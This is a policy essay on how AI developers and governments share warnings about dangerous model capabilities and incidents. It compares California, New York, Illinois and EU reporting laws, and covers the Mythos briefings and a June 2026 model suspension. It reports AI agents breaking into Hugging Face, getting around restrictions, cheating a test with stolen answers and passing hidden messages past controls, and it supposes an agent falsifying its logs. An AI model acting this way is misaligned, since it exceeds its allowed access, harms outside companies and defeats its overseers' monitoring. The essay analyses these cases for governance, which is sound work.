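On the day of the launch, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later, and the Bank of England was planning one. Anthropic announced the model the same day as the US meeting, so smaller banks knew it existed but not what Bessent and Powell had advised.

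The Washington meeting left no written record, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Yale Journal on Regulation commentary by a master's student in law. If one of the five banks is later hacked, its shareholders may argue that the directors ignored a warning, and neither side will be able to show what the warning was. The commentary proposes that regulators set out in advance when they will call such a meeting and who must attend, and send a confidential summary afterwards. This would reduce secrecy very little, since the only new document would go to people who already have the information.

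On 23 April Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. They came 16 days after the Mythos launch, too late for the staff to influence Anthropic's first list. Members of the committee saw a live demonstration on 13 May and asked why CISA seemed to have been left out. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the committee's senior Democrat and the chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee both missed the demonstration. Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency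 CIOs last month* (2026).

### How much say the White House had

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, saying "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026)). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described something closer to a joint decision, saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice. Both accounts could be true if the company first decided to wait and then told officials about its decision.

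In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to its Mythos model to about 120 organisations in total, according to The Star's *Report: White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new participants with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

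On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, roughly twice as many as it had planned in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed weeks of collaboration with the government and others. The White House therefore seems to have been fully consulted, and its objection may have delayed the expansion by about a month. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary suspended exports of two newer Anthropic models.

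### Complaints from Europe

European governments had less influence. In mid-April the European Commission was still "reaching out" to Anthropic (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). By early May Anthropic had briefed it on the model's abilities and risks, but the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, wanted European companies to be able to test their systems too (The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026)). Spain's economy minister made the same demand (The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026)). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*). Around the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join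 the project (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

### OpenAI's wider access and its warning about Astra

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. In April it released one version of GPT-5.4-Cyber fairly widely, with strong safeguards, and a less restricted version to defenders who passed its checks. Government applicants went through the same checks as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The company demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff and began briefing Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand within about a week of the release. It argued that this approach could also reach small organisations such as local water utilities, which would be unlikely to be among 50 selected partners. Wider access also gives attackers more chances to get past the safeguards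 or the checks, and OpenAI accepted that risk.

In August 2026 OpenAI went further and warned the public about a model it had not yet released. The company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Banks, foreign governments and local hospitals could all read the warning at the same time, without asking to be put on a list. OpenAI also issued the warning before it was certain, which gave defenders more time than if it had waited for a final result.

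But a public warning is much less useful than access. A hospital's IT manager who reads that a model may be extremely good at hacking doesn't learn which of the hospital's systems has a flaw. She can install overdue updates and perhaps ask for a bigger budget. Manion cautions that telling the public about a problem without offering a defence gives attackers an advantage. That applies more to naming a flaw than to announcing a capability. A laboratory can also combine a warning with access for selected defenders, as Anthropic did in April.

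### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

In both cases, the company decided who would hear and when. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) had proposed giving much of that job to a government office. It adapted the process for reporting software flaws to AI capabilities that could be used for both attack and defence. Laboratories, outside evaluators, independent researchers and others would report a capability to the office, which would judge how serious it was and pass the report to agencies, companies and others able to reduce the danger. A report about designing viruses might go to the health department and to firms that make DNA to order. The paper estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

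One of their examples closely resembles the Mythos case. A company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA verifies the result with its own testers and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies then work with the company to find and repair weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

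The United States has built parts of this system. The Commerce Department's centre tests models, and the president's June order asks for voluntary testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programmes for defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a new one with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. But President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required some reporting of test results, and Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

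In April, CISA already knew about Mythos from Anthropic but lacked access, staff and instructions, so a clearing house would not have solved its main problem. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted Congress to fund government testing and wanted a lead agency for each kind of danger, and these proposals address CISA's problems better. The clearing house would have been more useful for deciding which banks, utilities and agencies to tell next, which Anthropic and the White House decided together. It would also hold a collection of secrets that any hostile government would want to steal, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it would need extremely good security.

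Other countries might not trust an American office to protect their interests. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle even ordinary software flaws, and suggested a network of national coordinators. Such a network would probably work for AI capabilities too.

### Favouritism or a head start

Early access is worth money. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos, while five of its rivals got only a meeting. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn what the next attacks might look like before their competitors did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, but afterwards participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all partners, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. The security expert Bruce Schneier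 called the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to be alarmed.

Clark answered that defenders needed time. In April he predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would follow in a year to a year and a half, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated its cyber model on 22 June to a level that rivalled Mythos. The public head start over the next company therefore lasted about 11 weeks. By then Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That is a strong argument for telling somebody early, although finding a flaw does not guarantee that it gets repaired. In mid-April about 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired.

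How much organisations lose by not having access to Mythos depends on whose software is faulty. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a bank in Madrid gets the repair without needing access itself, but Microsoft won't look for flaws in software the bank wrote for its own use. The European ministers therefore had a good case for access to check their banks' own systems, and a weaker one for checking the products those banks buy. It is also unclear how exclusive Mythos's ability to find flaws was. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is presumably easier than finding it, but if small models can do both, restricting Mythos protected less than Anthropic hoped.

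The evidence for political favouritism is mixed. Anthropic chose the NSA even though the department above it was fighting the company in court, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't rewarding its friends. The White House objected much less to OpenAI's comparable model in June than to Anthropic's newest ones. But OpenAI aimed its model at security companies and researchers, while Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, so the White House may have been reacting to the wider release.

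Anthropic could address some of the suspicion by publishing more about how it chose its partners. Its stated criterion, that partners should build or maintain critical software, is sensible, though it fits the Linux Foundation better than a bank. Because most of the first partners are unnamed, outsiders can't check whether they meet it. Some may have good reasons for staying anonymous, but Anthropic could still publish how many organisations applied, how many it refused and why, without revealing any security flaws.

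## What incident reporting laws require

Anthropic largely decided whom to brief about Mythos. Developers have less freedom to choose whom they tell once something has gone wrong. California and the European Union already require them to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. But these laws cover fewer incidents than most people would expect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

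### The four regimes side by side

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. New York replaced the first version of its RAISE Act with one closer to California's law, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

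In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 turns this into specific steps for companies that sign it, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

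| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that one occurred | When it has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one occurred | When it becomes aware that its model was involved (Code) |
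| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | What is known of the harm, the events, the model, the response and the cause (Code) |
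| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Article 78 binds officials to secrecy |
| Who may hear next | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | National authorities, and countries with a confidentiality agreement |

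All three state laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if it finds that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The EU Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

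California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it determines that the event qualifies. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly prevents this argument by requiring only a reasonable belief. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) joins both tests with "or" and leaves unclear which one governs if they give different dates. The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

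The state laws require very little information. A developer must explain why the event qualifies as a reportable incident, but it doesn't have to give the cause, name the victims or describe the repair. In some cases, the explanation would require the developer to admit in writing that its model had deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. A cautious lawyer would want to be very sure before approving that statement. New York's new office can require more by regulation, including information discovered after the incident (New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026)).

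### What counts as a critical safety incident

New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the California and Illinois laws:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
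- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a developer has to report an event that has not yet hurt anyone only if it falls under the deception category. If foreign spies copied the weights of a laboratory's best model, for example, the laboratory would not have to report the theft under these laws until somebody was injured, although a government would want to know about it early.

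New York's first version was broader. It covered several kinds of event, including a model acting autonomously, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate). Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but developers would have had to report evidence that the risk had risen even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. When legislators adopted California's definition, they lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, but they also stopped requiring developers to report many incidents that cause no harm.

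### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds every element of that category uncertain. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the argument also applies to the other two laws.

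The first requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks a lot like cheating an examiner. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents could also be described as simply using every available means to solve the task, and in July no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report described agents passing messages through a service meant for software packages, which subverts a control but doesn't necessarily involve deception.

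The law also exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, so whether the exemption applies depends on how the behaviour is described. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but it meant the agents to attack set targets in a closed environment, not a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption arguably doesn't apply. This seems right, since the exemption is presumably meant to let laboratories test for deception without reporting every result.

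They expect the remaining element, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat, and a data theft with limited losses is far less serious than 50 deaths. Still, there is a decent argument that the incident meets this element. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. The incident also only has to demonstrate a greater risk, and OpenAI itself cited it as a reason stronger safeguards had become more urgent. This might persuade a court, but California's officials reached the opposite conclusion, and a developer that wanted to stay quiet could easily defend doing so.

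### One invented case under every law

Suppose in 2027 an agent under test takes data from an outside company on day 0. Nobody is hurt. The developer, which has signed the EU Code, discovers the theft on day 10 and establishes on day 12 which model was responsible and whose data it took.

| Law | Report due in the case as described | Report due if engineers find on day 20 that the agent falsified its logs |
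|---|---|---|
| California | None | Office of Emergency Services, by day 35 |
| New York | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by day 23 |
| Illinois | None | Emergency agency and attorney general, by day 23 |
| EU | AI Office, by day 17 | AI Office, by day 17 |

In the case as described, the developer does not have to report to any state agency, because the agent hurt nobody and deceived nobody. Falsified logs would probably count as deception, but the state deadlines in the last column also assume that the discovery demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the developer had grounds on day 12 to believe that both conditions were met, it would have to report by day 15 in New York and Illinois and by day 27 in California.

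The EU deadline applies only if the breach counts as serious. It would move to day 15 if the developer already knew on day 10 that one of its models was involved, which is likely if it found the theft in its own test records. A developer that hadn't signed the Code would have no fixed deadline but would have to report without undue delay. It is arguable whether the duty extends to a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's notice to the EU doesn't settle this, because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market.

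None of the four regimes requires the developer to tell the company whose data the agent took. In the case described, the developer could comply with all three state laws without telling anyone.

### Duties on the victim, and the unfinished federal rule

The outside company may have legal duties of its own. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a 72-hour deadline for telling a supervisory authority about a breach of personal data, and companies can be fined for missing it. But the 72 hours start only when the company becomes aware of the breach, so the deadline doesn't apply while the company hasn't noticed the breach and the developer hasn't told it.

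The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, has the same limitation. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements don't bind companies until CISA's final rule takes effect, and that rule must define which companies and incidents are covered. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026.

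Even once finished, CISA's rule would mostly require the victim to report an incident. A hospital that found an AI agent in its records would have to tell CISA, but the laboratory running the agent would have to only if the rule also covered the laboratory and the incident disrupted the laboratory's own systems. CISA's web portal accepts voluntary as well as mandatory reports, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so a laboratory could report there without waiting for the rule.

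### Reporting before the answers are known

A laboratory investigates an incident partly to find out whether its model deceived anyone and how dangerous it is, but the state laws make it answer both questions before it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to help answer these questions, and that an agency often cannot judge deception or danger without more information. The categories that depend on harm, by contrast, cover incidents the government will probably already know about, such as a model contributing to 50 deaths.

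A reasonable-belief standard lowers the certainty that a developer needs, but it only partly helps because the developer still has to believe that every element is present. Suppose a company gives each of the three elements in the Hugging Face analysis a 60% chance of being met, and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The company could think each element more likely than not and still reasonably conclude that it probably has nothing to report.

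Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risk. An unexpected action, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could each require a report. So could the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. A developer could send a simple notice while it was still containing the incident and a full report afterwards. Agencies would have some power to adjust the list, because a type of event may no longer be worth reporting once everyone understands it.

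GovAI's 2026 proposals, as Hoefer summarises them, would extend reporting to near-misses and encourage candid, early reports. Near-misses fit easily into existing definitions of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), for example, defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or could have done. GovAI also says that current regimes don't reliably lead to independent investigations. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation, and OpenAI's voluntary one left important questions open.

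OpenAI has already adopted its own broad trigger for reporting incidents. In September 2026 it said it would report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, whether or not anyone had been harmed, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). It published six cases the same day, none with significant consequences. This suggests that a laboratory can work with a broad trigger, at least one it sets itself. But OpenAI can change the rule at any time, and Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

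A broader trigger would not help if the law covers nobody involved. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's law, cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. Such models may well fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state laws also put the duty to report on whoever trained the model, so Trajectory Labs, as the operator, would have had no duty to report when its agents attacked Epoch AI's website, however bad the damage.

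### Too many reports, and too little candour

One objection to a broad trigger is that agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, mostly in tests and with no known tangible harm (Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that regulators may become overloaded as reports increase. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, favours narrow triggers for formal reports and would leave near-misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that confusing incident reporting with information sharing can produce rules too broad to act on.

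How badly reports overload an agency depends mostly on how long it spends on each one. Suppose that laboratories file 30,000 notices a year and that each official works 1,800 hours a year. The agency needs about three officials if reading and sorting a notice takes ten minutes, and about 133 if it investigates each notice for eight hours. Overload is therefore a good argument against requiring a long report and a full inquiry for every odd event, but a weak argument against requiring short notices. Developers could also combine similar minor cases into a periodic report, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

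The other objection is that a broad duty would make companies less frank because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against them. A developer could write as little as possible, or search its records less thoroughly so that it finds less to report. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report and is the only official who can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

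Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report candidly. In the United States, aviation workers can report near-misses confidentially to NASA, a neutral party, and typically receive limited immunity. *AI incident reporting*, a review of reporting rules in several industries, notes that observers credit this approach with much of the system's success. Because the scheme is voluntary, it doesn't show that people would be as candid if the law required them to report. European aviation rules are closer to what an AI law would need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a 2014 EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people who report.

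These schemes are mainly designed to reassure individual pilots and mechanics, while the AI laws require a company to report on itself. Immunity for a whole company would be much harder to justify, since it could protect executives who cut corners. A narrower option is to protect only the report. CIRCIA generally stops regulators from punishing a company based on information they obtained solely through its report, and it keeps the report out of evidence in court, but the underlying facts remain usable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms that disclose near-misses liability protection or a "good faith" credit with regulators. The reporting sections of the three state laws keep reports out of public records requests but offer no similar protection in court.

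### Who can read a report after it is filed

Companies have sensible reasons to want confidentiality, since a detailed report might contain trade secrets or help an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to under-report. Arnold and Llerena agree that a stronger law would need clear confidentiality rules. But the current rules can also keep reports from officials who could act on them.

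California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may, but don't have to, pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York's office may consider those risks but doesn't have to, and it can share reports with any "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. The California and Illinois laws don't mention other states, so an Illinois official who learns of an incident within three days has no clear authority to warn California, which might otherwise not hear of it for another 12 days.

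Legislators are only sure to get an annual summary, with the details anonymised and combined. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's by 2029. If California's office reviews an incident in February 2027, legislators may first read about it 11 months later, without the company's name. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes published records of actual incidents and coverage of near-misses in its criteria for judging a government's reporting system. The three state laws don't cover near-misses, and the annual summaries may be too general to count as records of specific incidents.

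The strictest limits on sharing apply to capability findings. Every three months or so, large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A summary might disclose that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, before any incident has happened. California and Illinois restrict these summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", and their rules on sharing reports with other parts of government don't mention the summaries. A state official could perhaps argue that a federal biosecurity expert needs to know, but neither law clearly permits the disclosure. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and the federal government would usually have to respond. New York lets its office share the summaries.

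The EU's rules are also strict but allow some sharing abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Article 78(5) lets them share this information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries that have agreed to keep it confidential. An American agency could therefore learn about an incident at an American laboratory from the Commission, if the US and the EU had signed such an agreement.

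The state laws also allow for a federal reporting system. If California designates a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to its own rules, a developer can comply by following it instead, without sending the state a report. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send the state's office a copy at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

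## How the US executive branch receives reports and acts on them in private

California gives a laboratory one office to report to, one definition of an incident and one main deadline. At the federal level, several bodies seek reports of AI incidents, and nearly everything a laboratory tells them is voluntary. But federal officials can do much more in response than California's can. In June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide within hours, and the department did not disclose its reason at the time.

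### Where a federal report can go

In early December 2026 these were the main bodies that a laboratory could tell:

| Body | Who runs it | What it hears about | Must a laboratory tell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The head of NIST, as acting director | Control incidents and near-misses | No |
| Super Intelligence Security Center | The NSA | Control incidents and near-misses | No |
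| CISA | The Department of Homeland Security | Computer break-ins | In some cases, once CISA's rule takes effect |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Software flaws | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence | Any incident | The Force says yes, but no statute does |

Gold Eagle opened on 14 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a clearing house where agencies and volunteer companies work together to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. The order that created it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also directs it to coordinate scanning for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other. This is part of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted from a federal coordinator, but it only covers flaws in software, so a laboratory that found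 its model was good at designing biological viruses would have to report that elsewhere.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue companies, so a laboratory would be unwise to treat a request from the Force as mere advice.

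Michael is responsible for building the system through which laboratories will report. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems. The Force must also send the president recommendations within 120 days, which means by the first half of February 2027, whether the count starts from the announcement or from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter.

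The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the group is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force and organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. A lawyer advising a laboratory would therefore have to assume that prosecutors might read whatever the laboratory told the Force, which gives the laboratory a reason to disclose less.

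Several of these channels also lead to the same person, Clayton. In November Trump removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, and Clayton is filling in while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation (Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026)). Clayton now runs the intelligence community, the Force and the cyber director's office, so a laboratory could brief all three and still depend on one official's judgment. CISA, which lost more than a third of its staff, should become more useful. Townhall reports that the agency is dropping its hiring limits and plans to add 200 "mission-critical" employees and then at least 400 more.

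### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The company and the department then negotiated privately for 18 days. On 26 June a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the export controls entirely.

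This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The senators criticized the suspension, but the length they give for it matches other accounts.

The directive cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. According to the senators, the concern was later explained as a "narrow jailbreak finding". They don't say who gave this explanation or when, but it was public by the time they wrote on 3 August.

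The department had a reason to keep the jailbreak's wording secret, since anyone who learned it could try it on Fable 5 after the model returned, or on other companies' models. Officials seem to have had much less reason to withhold the fact that the problem was a jailbreak. Users already know that people look for ways past safeguards, and nobody could use this jailbreak on the two models while they were off. Customers could have learned from a one-sentence explanation that the problem was a safeguard Anthropic might repair, rather than, say, a foreign spy in the company.

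The people affected had very different amounts of say:

| Who | When they heard | What say they had |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By 12 June | None known over the directive itself, but it negotiated the terms of its removal |
| Customers | When the models stopped working | None |
| Trusted partners | Unknown | Unknown, but they regained Mythos 5 four days before the controls ended |
| OpenAI | By 26 June | It discussed its own next model with officials |
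| The five senators | Unknown | They asked for an explanation on 3 August |

On the ladder of involvement, the department at most informed Anthropic of the directive, and began consulting the company only after both models were off. An hour's consultation might have changed the result. If officials wanted to stop only foreigners from using the models, Anthropic could have told them it had no way to do this quickly. They might then have ordered it to block certain countries or customers, or given it a day to repair the safeguard. If they expected a worldwide shutdown, they got what they wanted, but the directive's wording hid its real scope.

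The department's haste is partly defensible because a warning to Anthropic's customers would also have warned anyone using the jailbreak, and officials may have believed that someone was. But this argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, which needed to know about the jailbreak to fix it. It also justifies silence only on the first day, because everyone could tell from the suspension that something was wrong.

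OpenAI's experience in the same month was closer to consultation. It limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after discussions with the administration. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes this as a two-week restricted release and suspects that laboratories cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. The government had just taken a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI can't have felt entirely free to refuse.

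The secrecy also harmed organizations that had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Hospitals, banks and universities that used Anthropic's models learned without warning that the government could cut off an important supplier, for reasons they could not see and for an unknown length of time. The senators worry that such customers will turn to Chinese models, and say that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched.

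### Executive Order 14409 and its private rules

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models, ten days before the suspension. Less than two weeks before signing it, he had declined to sign a very similar order because he feared it would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive change cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

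The order asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so the government would see it before the banks and software companies that hope to defend themselves with it. The director of the NSA decides which models the review covers. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* reports that the tests for this decision are classified, and that the order says the process is not a permitting requirement.

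The order gave officials until 1 August to work out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, NIST and the Pentagon among those responsible. On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework.

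Some of the framework's contents still reached the press. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A source familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk". Several officials share the review, so no single agency is in charge. They would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit its use by the developer's own employees. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt.

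Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible. But laboratories use models internally well before launch, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased. A review that starts 30 days before launch would often come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use. The review also covers capabilities rather than incidents, so a laboratory can submit a model without mentioning anything the model's agents did during training.

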